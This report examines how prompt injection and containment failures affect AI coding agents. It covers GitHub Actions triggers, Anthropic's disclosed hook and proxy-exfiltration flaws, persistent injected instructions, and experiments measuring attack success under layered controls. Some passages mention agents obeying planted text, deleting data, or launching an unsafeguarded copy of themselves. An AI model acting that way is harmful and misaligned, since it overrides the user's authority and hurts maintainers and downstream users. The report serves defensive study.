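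| Sensitive access | Moves the key out of the project and uses a machine with no other secrets | Little, unless the tests need the key |
| Changes and communication | Gives the agent a disposable copy with no network, and applies the result by hand | The agent can work, but the maintainer has to review and upload the result |

Removing the key is probably the least disruptive option for a public project, because anyone can read the code anyway. But thousands of people may install that code, so permission to publish it counts as access to a sensitive system, and the maintainer would have to withhold that permission as well.

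An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts with internet access and no private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The rule Dongol analysed also makes a permanent change, withdrawing dangerous tools once the agent has read untrusted text.

Meta says that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance when a user blindly confirms a warning. This matters a lot for coding agents, given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved. The rule also doesn't address an agent's own mistakes. The internal coding agent in Meta's example reads only material from trusted authors and has access to some production systems. It could comply with the rule and still delete a database while trying to help.

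### When a public comment starts the agent

A maintainer who runs an agent on their own computer at least decides when it runs. GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, can start an agent whenever someone comments on an issue. The job receives a token, which is a temporary credential for the project, and may also receive the project's stored secrets. If anyone is allowed to trigger the job, a stranger can choose when the agent runs and what text it reads, and the agent can have all three of Meta's properties with nobody supervising it.

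GitHub already restricts jobs triggered by some outside events. When a stranger proposes a change from their own copy of a project, the ordinary pull-request event gives the job a read-only token and no other secrets. A related event, `pull_request_target`, supplies the secrets and a more powerful token because the job is meant to run only the project's own code. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* warns that this protection disappears if the job runs the stranger's code, and that jobs started by comments carry the same risk. From 2 December 2026, GitHub plans to enforce a new default policy that blocks `pull_request_target` in public projects that haven't set their own policy. The default doesn't block comment events, so maintainers have to restrict those themselves.

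GitHub advises that these jobs inspect a stranger's code only as data and never run it. An ordinary program can do this reliably, but an agent that can run commands may not, because the text it reads can influence what it runs next. In April 2026 SecurityWeek reported that researchers had hijacked several companies' agents in GitHub workflows through pull requests, issues and comments.

The companies' main default protection is to restrict who can start the agent. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* lets only users with write access start it, unless the project lists others. Anthropic's *Security* (2025), the notes for its own GitHub action, sets the same requirement and also excludes bots by default. Anthropic calls opening the action to other users a significant risk and says this is suitable only for workflows with very few permissions, such as labelling issues.

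Checking who started the agent doesn't establish who wrote the text it reads. If a maintainer starts an agent on the stranger's issue, the maintainer passes the check and the extra line still enters the prompt. OpenAI therefore also tells projects to clean the text of issues and pull requests, and to check it for hidden text, before giving it to Codex.

Write access is also broad. Anyone who has it can read all the secrets configured for the repository, according to GitHub's *Secure use reference*. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) introduced rules that let a project accept code from a contributor without letting that person start workflows.

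The remaining advice aims to limit what a hijacked job can do. GitHub recommends a token that can only read the project's contents by default, with more permissions only for jobs that need them. OpenAI's action removes administrator rights before Codex starts, to protect secrets in the machine's memory. OpenAI warns that a read-only sandbox isn't enough to protect those secrets. It also advises running Codex last so that later steps don't inherit its changes. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions its holder may take. For an agent that labels issues, these measures could reduce the worst result of an attack to a wrong label.

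The Copilot cloud agent requires human action at several points. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* says that only users with write access can start it, that it can push only to its own branches, and that workflows wait until someone with write access approves them. The person who requested the work can't approve the resulting pull request, so in a project that requires approval, someone else has to review it.

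### GitHub's layered workflow

GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents inside GitHub Actions, goes further in separating the agent from its effects. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't. A run has five main stages:

1. Software checks the role of whoever triggered the run and cleans the incoming text.
2. The agent works in a container behind a firewall, with read-only access to GitHub. Separate containers hold the keys for the model and the tools.
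3. When the agent wants to post a comment or open a pull request, the system stores the request without carrying it out.
4. After the agent exits, software checks the type, number and content of the requests and removes any secrets. A project might allow at most three pull requests per run, for example.
5. A separate job with write permission carries out whatever passes.

The system also keeps logs at each boundary so someone can reconstruct a run that went wrong. In the running example, the stranger's line could still lead the agent to ask for a harmful comment or code change, but the agent would have no keys to steal and couldn't publish anything itself.

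Much depends on how the project configures these stages. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains that a project can let the final job merge pull requests automatically, and its settings determine whether anyone reviews them first. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes a July 2026 demonstration of an attack on a workflow that could read a public issue, read private repositories and post publicly. Meta warns against combining all three abilities, and the layers around the agent didn't make the combination safe.

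### Three failures that Anthropic disclosed

In its May 2026 post on containment, Anthropic described several failures in its own products and tests. Three show how harm can bypass a control that works as intended.

Claude Code's trust dialog relied on nothing in a project folder being able to act before the user answered. But the program read the project's settings as it started, and those settings could define a hook, a command that the harness runs automatically. A developer who opened a stranger's project just to review a change could therefore run the stranger's code before the dialog appeared. The model wasn't involved, so better training or an automated reviewer wouldn't have helped. Claude Code's command sandbox doesn't cover hooks either. A boundary around the whole program, such as a container without the developer's credentials, could have limited the damage. Anthropic fixed the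 problem by making the program wait for the user's answer.

The network limit in Claude Cowork failed because its proxy checked where data was going but not whose account would receive it. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so the proxy allowed their address. An outside party showed that a hostile file in the user's workspace could make Claude upload other files to an attacker's account on those servers.

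Either an account check or a quarantine that treated workspace files as untrusted could have stopped the upload. Anthropic chose the account check, and a proxy inside the virtual machine now accepts only requests that carry the session's own token. The proxy has to run there because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. The fix protects only one destination, and any other approved site where strangers can open accounts may need a similar check.

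In the third failure, the internal exercise of February 2026, an employee pasted a researcher's harmful task into Claude Code, and the agent completed it in 24 of 25 runs. The task had arrived in an email that looked like ordinary collaboration. Anthropic's model-level defences are designed to catch actions that don't match the user's request, but here the request came from the user. Limits on file access and network connections could still have blocked the task. Anthropic recommends such limits but describes no product change in response.

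After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on the company's Slack, and a colleague pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. Anthropic then added a marker to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up the text.

Anthropic also concludes that adding a layer can introduce new faults, especially if the layer is custom-made. The established isolation software in its products held, while the parts the company had built around it failed.

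### Bad text that returns later

Meta's rule applies within a session, but starting a new session doesn't always clear away untrusted text, because agents increasingly keep material from one session to the next. Hostile text can persist in memory and project instruction files, and Anthropic also lists shared workspaces and the saved state of scheduled agents.

Suppose the stranger's issue leads the agent to add a line to the project's instruction file. The next day, the maintainer asks for an unrelated change. The agent reads no issue, so the new session appears to have no untrusted input, but the stranger's words are now among its standing instructions. In auto mode, the automated reviewer also receives those instructions, so the same line could influence both the agent and the reviewer. Anthropic expects more products to need to screen saved material when a session starts.

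Anthropic warns that if a sandboxed session can write to Claude Code's configuration, it may leave behind hooks, permission rules or tool servers that take effect outside the sandbox at the next launch. Anthropic's sandbox runtime blocks the riskiest of these writes, but users have to block writes to some other configuration folders themselves. Anthropic also tells users that after an unattended run they should review everything the session could write to.

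Build pipelines can carry files forward in a similar way. GitHub Actions keeps a cache of files to make later jobs faster. Jobs that outsiders could trigger used to be able to write to the main branch's cache, and a trusted job might later load those files, even if the project had given the two jobs quite different permissions. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that jobs outsiders can trigger can now only read that cache by default.

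### An experiment with combined controls

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compares fixed policy, human approval and origin tracking, separately and together. Its 13 tasks use 12 simulated tools for work such as reading email, editing files and changing industrial settings. One step in each task returns text containing a planted instruction. A separate program checks whether any action exceeds what the user authorised.

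The strictest fixed policy allowed only the tools and details the user's task needed, and restricted where confidential data could go. The researchers tested it with two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, in 156 attacked runs and 78 ordinary runs for each model and defence.

| Control | Attacks that succeeded, 1.5B | Attacks that succeeded, 7B | Ordinary tasks finished, 1.5B | Ordinary tasks finished, 7B |
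|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% | 50% | 99% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 55% | 59% | 100% |
| Marked text and a detector | 10% | 0% | 37% | 100% |
| List of allowed tools | 42% | 67% | 78% | 99% |
| Task-specific policy | 1% | 8% | 71% | 99% |
| Task-specific policy, marked text and a detector | 0% | 0% | 44% | 100% |

The task-specific policy stopped most attacks, although the smaller model still attempted them in 64 percent of runs and the larger in 84 percent. It also helped the smaller model finish more ordinary work, because it blocked the model's own unauthorised actions. All 14 successful attacks involved the same task, in which the attacker wanted the agent to put a false statement in a report it was allowed to write. An agent that weakened a security check while making a permitted repair would pose a similar problem.

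The near-zero rates are partly due to the experiment's design, since the policy used the same list of authorised actions as the program that scored the results. Real projects rarely have such a list. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and both models are far weaker than the ones in current coding agents.

Aljumaily and colleagues studied human approval and origin tracking only in simulation. They assumed a reviewer who catches at most 90 percent of harmful requests, and fewer as routine approvals and repeated attempts accumulate. Once a session had read untrusted text, origin tracking sent even fairly minor actions to the reviewer. The table shows the results for a model that obeys every planted instruction and keeps trying, with harm rated from 0 to 10 based on the tool involved.

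| Simulated controls | Attacks that succeeded | Runs with a severe action | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |
| Human approval and origin tracking | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |
| Task-specific policy | 23% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Task-specific policy and approval of severe actions | 23% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Task-specific policy, human approval and origin tracking | 9% | 0% | 0.26 |

Asking a reviewer about severe actions added no protection, because the policy had already blocked all of them. The reviewer helped only when origin tracking sent them minor actions that the policy couldn't classify. Without a policy, the reviewer caught fewer harmful requests as the agent kept asking. Even a reviewer who always caught 90 percent of harmful requests would have about an 88 percent chance of approving at least one of 20 (1 − 0.9²⁰).

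With human approval and origin tracking in place, the share of runs with severe actions fell from 100 to 17.3 percent when the harness allowed one request per run and refused the rest. Codex's limit on repeated refusals works in a similar way.

The simulated reviewer is far more alert than the people in Anthropic's test, who refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. With a reviewer like them, the combined design would lose most of the benefit of human approval, and average harm would move back towards 0.69. The policy's contribution wouldn't change, but it depends on how complete the policy is. When each rule had a one in five chance of being missing, average harm under the policy alone rose to 1.62. Adding human approval and origin tracking reduced it to 0.80.

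### When miss rates multiply

The share of harmful actions that get past two controls is the first control's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate among the actions the first one missed. Multiplying their overall miss rates gives the same result only if the failures are independent. If each control misses 10 percent of harmful actions, independent failures let 1 percent through. If both controls miss the same actions, 10 percent get through, as many as with one control alone.

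In Anthropic's tester study, people and auto mode missed the same commands only slightly more often than they would have if their misses were independent, but the commands weren't written to get past both. An attacker who can keep trying will look for text that does, so an average over a fixed set of attacks may greatly understate how often both fail.

Several things can make two controls fail together:

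- The same text may reach both. OpenAI's reviewer, unlike Anthropic's, reads tool output, so one passage might mislead both it and the agent.
- An agent and a reviewer built on similar models may share blind spots.
- Both may rely on the same mistaken belief about the user. In the pasted-task exercise, any check that took the user's message as proof of consent would have failed along with the model.
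- Both may depend on the same machine or credential. GitHub warns that one job in a workflow can interfere with another, and Jarmak describes a database incident in which the live data and the means of recovering it were within reach of the same failure.
- One tired person may approve a harmful action and also let it run outside the sandbox.

Designers sometimes make one control depend on another to save effort. In one simulation, Aljumaily and colleagues paired a weaker policy with two versions of human approval, one of which relied more on origin tracking to decide when to ask. When tracking worked perfectly, severe actions occurred in fewer than 2 percent of runs under both versions. When tracking failed completely, the rate stayed at 1.7 percent in the version that still asked about severe actions, but rose to 7.7 percent in the version that relied more on tracking.

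One layer can also interfere with another. The virtual machine that contained Claude Cowork kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

Controls are more likely to fail independently when they rely on different information and different parts of the system. A network limit, for example, works without interpreting the untrusted text or the user's intent. The table compares how each control would probably handle the failures discussed here.

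| Failure | Fixed boundary | Human approval | Automated reviewer | Quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project settings run before the user trusts the folder | Limits the damage if it surrounds the whole program | No, the dialog comes too late | No, the model hasn't acted yet | No, the harness reads the settings itself |
| Data leaves through an approved destination | Only if it checks the account as well as the address | Only if the person notices the account | Unlikely, the request looks ordinary | Yes, if it treats the hostile file as untrusted |
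| An employee pastes in a harmful task | Yes, if it protects the credentials or blocks the destination | Unlikely, the employee already wants the task done | Only with a rule that the user can't override | No, the text counts as the user's own |
| Bad text returns from memory or an instruction file | Only if those files are read-only | Only if the harness asks about the change | Uncertain, some file edits skip review | Only if the saved text keeps its label |
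| A public comment starts an agent in a build pipeline | Limits the damage if the job has no secrets and few permissions | Yes, if a trusted person starts the job and checks the result | May catch an action that doesn't fit the job | Limits the agent to proposing actions |
| A permitted repair contains a harmful change | No | Only with a careful reading of the code | Unlikely, ordinary edits may skip review | Blocks injected orders but not false claims |

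## What the controls cost in daily work

Each control makes some ordinary work slower or more awkward. A maintainer who has to answer a prompt every few minutes, or find out why the tests no longer start, may decide that the protection isn't worth the trouble. OpenAI came to expect this while building an agent that reviews code: "A system that is slow, noisy, or cumbersome will be bypassed." OpenAI accepted a few more missed bugs so that developers would trust the ones the agent reported.

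The people these controls inconvenience often aren't the ones who benefit most. A maintainer loses time to approval prompts, but a bad release may mostly harm the project's users. In a company, security staff may choose the sandbox and leave developers to deal with the tools it breaks.

### Waiting for an answer

A permission prompt takes seconds to answer, but the action waits until somebody answers it. Trębacz and colleagues found that the default approvals in Codex often made long background sessions impossible. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The figure is Anthropic's own, and it doesn't measure how much time the user saves.

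Waiting for approval wastes more time when one person runs several agents or leaves them unattended. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who usually has three or four sessions open at once. The engineer once started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. An unanswered approval prompt early in that run could have wasted most of the night.

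Some users still accept the interruptions when a mistake would be serious. An engineer at Gusto, a technology company for small businesses, normally uses auto mode but turns it off when working on production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. Anthropic chose the customers in Vorwerck's article, so their experience may be better than average.

### Tools that stop working in a sandbox

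Anthropic calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability. Approving another website is easy enough, but some common tools have to be set up differently to work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and others don't work there at all. The table lists examples from Anthropic's documentation.

| Task | In the sandbox | Documented remedy | What the remedy gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
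| Running JavaScript tests with Jest | May hang or fail | Turn off a file-watching helper | Nothing |
| Running containers with Docker | Fails | Run the necessary Docker commands outside the sandbox | Those commands have the user's full access |
| Using git over SSH on a Mac | Fails even for an allowed site | Connect over HTTPS | Nothing, but the user needs a suitable credential |
| Connecting to a database | Usually fails even for an allowed site | Run that script outside the sandbox, with a prompt each time | The script has the user's full access |
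| Testing against a server on the same Mac | Fails | Allow connections to local ports | Commands can reach every service listening on the machine |

Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting*, a guide from an open-source project, warns that an overly strict sandbox produces errors that look like unrelated bugs, such as a message that an address is already in use or that Docker can't be reached. Developers could spend an hour debugging their own code before suspecting the sandbox. The guide lists each symptom with its cause and the setting to loosen.

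Several of these remedies move a tool outside the sandbox. The tool then runs with the user's full access, and Anthropic warns that the agent may be able to influence what the tool does by editing a project file it acts on. A maintainer who makes an exception for Docker to get the tests running may give up more protection than they realise. If a tool needs only one more folder or site, Anthropic recommends allowing access to it and keeping the tool in the sandbox.

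The sandbox may also fail to start. Recent versions of Ubuntu, a common form of Linux, block a feature the sandbox needs, and someone has to change the system's security settings to allow it. By default, Claude Code then runs commands without the sandbox so that people can keep working. The command-line tool from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, doesn't start if its sandbox can't. Companies can require the same of Claude Code, but it will then exit at startup whenever it runs directly on Windows, which the sandbox doesn't support.

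A company that enforces the sandbox also has to maintain exceptions to it. Under enforcement, Claude Code ignores most exceptions set in a project's files, so an administrator has to find out what each team's tools need or leave developers to add exceptions in their personal settings. The 84 percent fall in permission prompts that Anthropic measured doesn't account for this work.

### A virtual machine that won't start

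Stronger isolation can make a product less reliable. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, first ran entirely inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. According to Anthropic, the product was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start. The agent couldn't help the user find the fault, because it ran inside that virtual machine.

Anthropic moved the agent's loop onto the host, so Claude can now respond when the virtual machine crashes and help fix it. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still limits which files and network addresses the agent's code can reach.

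Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine, where they were hard to audit and tended to break when the machine was updated. Some couldn't work there because they needed to communicate with other programs on the host, such as a database. These servers now run like any other software the user installs, and administrators decide which ones to allow. This probably gave up more protection than moving the loop did, since the virtual machine no longer confines a faulty or malicious server.

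Companies that use Cowork also lose some security monitoring, because the software that checks their computers for attacks can't inspect the inside of the virtual machine and detects it only as a single process. A security team may therefore fail to notice in time that someone has hijacked the agent, and may break rules that require it to monitor every computer.

### Tokens and false blocks

An automated reviewer spares the user most approval prompts, but it uses tokens for every action it checks. In August 2026 Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for these tokens. It planned to do the same for Enterprise and cloud customers.

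In a thread on OpenAI's forum titled *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a Codex user asked whether the automatic reviewer's tokens counted against paid limits. Someone replied that anyone who found the usage too high could turn the reviewer off and approve actions by hand. Users who do so go back to answering the prompts that the reviewer was meant to replace. One complaint is too little evidence to estimate how many tokens the reviewer typically uses.

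False blocks also waste time. Anthropic measured a false-block rate of 0.4 percent when auto mode was new. At that rate, a session with 500 similar harmless tool calls would have about two false blocks, which would delay most work only slightly.

Gusto found that about 10 percent of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026 contained a block. Anthropic takes this as evidence that auto mode is useful without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't separate correct blocks from mistakes. At a false-block rate of 0.4 percent, about 10 percent of entirely harmless sessions with 26 calls each would contain at least one block (1 − 0.996²⁶). The one Gusto engineer who commented on specific blocks found them justified.

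### How users loosen the settings

Many Claude Code users have reduced the number of prompts by weakening the approval gate. Anthropic reports these figures for June 2026:

- 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands.
- 5 percent allowed any shell command.
- Another 43 percent had rules that in practice amount to the same, such as one that allows every Python script.
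- 25 percent of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

Very broad rules are common, but it's unclear whether the 5 and 43 percent refer to all active users or only to those who had written a rule. If they refer to all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they refer only to those who had written a rule, about a quarter of all active users wrote a very broad one (48 percent of 49.5 percent).

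Anthropic also reports that 62 percent of users had either switched off permission prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure is harder to interpret because it combines users who stopped the prompts for one harmless test command with users who removed every check. A very broad rule may also be sensible inside a disposable container, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of these users used one.

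A broad rule is risky because it stays in force after the work it was made for is done. Suppose the maintainer allowed all Python scripts months ago to avoid repeatedly approving the tests. If the stranger's line now leads the agent to write a script that sends out the settings file, Manual mode runs it without showing the maintainer a prompt that might have revealed the attack. Trębacz and colleagues found one Codex configuration with a rule that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with its safeguards off.

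### Rules written before the agent starts

In principle, people could avoid most prompts without giving the agent such broad permission if they thought about their rules before it started work. Yan's August 2026 experiment, with 113 people from outside the software industry, also tested this. Before supervising the simulated assistant, one group wrote four standing rules, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. For each, they chose whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first, or never do it.

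| | Approved every action | Model handled some actions | Wrote standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Out-of-scope actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |

Standing rules cut the number of prompts by about two fifths, but the people who wrote them blocked a smaller share of the actions that went beyond the user's request than people who were asked to approve each action. The adjusted difference was 20.1 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rules didn't reliably save time either. The adjusted saving was 12.9 seconds, but the data are consistent with anything from a saving of 46 seconds to a loss of 21.

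The main reason is that 114 of the 140 rules were "ask" rules, which settled nothing in advance. Another 16 were "never" rules and 10 were "allow" rules. Of the 245 out-of-scope actions that this group faced, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 prompted the participants for a decision, and they approved 133. Participants had therefore approved nine in ten of the out-of-scope actions that went ahead.

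Choosing "ask" was reasonable, because participants didn't know which actions were coming and one category could cover very different cases. "Send or publish information" covered both a reply to a dinner host and a public post about the user's travels. "Never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the task required. But a "never" rule for private information would not have blocked any required action, because every action in that category was out of scope. Even so, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for it.

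The experiment doesn't show why this group approved so many of the requests it received. Some of the strictest participants had already blocked actions with "never" rules, which would raise the approval rate for the rest. That can't explain the whole gap, because the 39.6 percent in the table includes those blocked actions. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't test this. Nineteen of the 35 participants joined after random assignment had ended, but the gap was similar, at 25 points, among those in the original random sample.

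Participants who wrote rules would probably need less time with longer use. They spent about 98 of their 129 seconds answering prompts, which leaves roughly 31 seconds for writing the rules. On a second day like the first, they would need only the 98 seconds, compared with 142 for people who approved every action. Their weaker blocking might well continue, since the same rules would send them the same kinds of action to decide on.

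### Would developers write better rules?

Yan's 20-point gap is a poor guide to what would happen with coding agents. Developers can write much narrower rules, because they often know which commands a project needs. Running one project's tests is a familiar action that means much the same each time, so a single "allow" can be enough, which was rarely true of Yan's four broad categories. Developers may also have more at stake than participants in a simulated day.

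Anthropic's figures suggest that developers tend to make a different mistake from Yan's participants, who mostly postponed their decisions. Many Claude Code users made one very broad decision and were no longer asked. Yan's experiment shows that a rule prevents a prompt only if it settles the decision in advance, and for developers the hard part is making that rule narrow enough.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 50.5 percent of developers said they constrain the agent before it starts, while 22.4 percent said they refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time. More than half (56.1 percent) wanted finer controls over permissions or resources. One respondent wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools so they wouldn't have to pay constant attention.

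Narrow rules take work to maintain, however. The manager of platform engineering at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, told Vorwerck that maintaining lists of approved commands by hand was tedious, and that the agent's combined commands were still rejected. After switching to auto mode, the manager made one adjustment to stop the reviewer from approving messages to other people. Engineers at Nuro block the most dangerous commands, such as ones that delete whole folders. Rules like these are easier to maintain because they cover only a few serious cases and don't affect ordinary coding.

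Yan suggests that after repeated approvals, software could propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient, and ask the user to confirm it. Salerno and colleagues' warning applies here too, because the repeated approvals may come from fatigue. The confirmation gives the user a chance to reconsider, but only if they read the proposed rule.

### Does auto mode increase output?

Anthropic reports that among Team and Enterprise adopters, auto mode users produce about 25 percent more pull requests. A gain is plausible, because an agent that stops less often can finish more work. But Anthropic gives no method, period or comparison group, so readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from auto mode.

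The people who chose auto mode may already have been more productive. Someone who runs four agents at once will probably open more pull requests than someone who runs one, and also has more reason to switch off routine prompts. If so, some of the difference in output between people who use auto mode and people who don't would come from how they work rather than from auto mode.

Evidence from a similar case supports this concern. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers when the company introduced Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Engineers who had been creating at least two pull requests a week had 34 percent higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who had created none, and 31 percent higher odds of continuing to use it.

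Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated how many pull requests early adopters would have merged without the tools, using 15 months of earlier records and the output of engineers who never used them. The adopters merged 24.0 percent more than this estimate, with a 95 percent interval from 14.5 to 33.7. As a check, the researchers repeated the calculation as if the tools had arrived in October 2025, three months before the real rollout, and found a change of −1.1 percent, which is consistent with no effect.

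A second analysis compared each engineer's output in different weeks, which removes lasting differences between people. Engineers merged 50.1 percent more pull requests in weeks when they used the agents on at least five days than in weeks without them. But engineers may have used the agents most when the work was well suited to them, so Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat this result as an association.

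Microsoft's 24 percent doesn't confirm Anthropic's 25 percent, because Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated the effect of using a command-line agent at all and didn't compare permission modes. Merged pull requests are also an imperfect measure of output, since counting them favors small, frequent changes and can miss problems such as added complexity. Someone also has to review the extra code, and many developers already find code review demanding.

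The best test would assign teams to auto mode or manual approval at random, then measure merged work, later corrections and time spent on review. A rougher test could use Anthropic's change of default in August 2026, when new sessions on some plans moved to auto mode but Enterprise customers still had to choose it. Comparing how output changed in the two groups would remove much of the self-selection, although Enterprise customers may differ in ways that affect their output.
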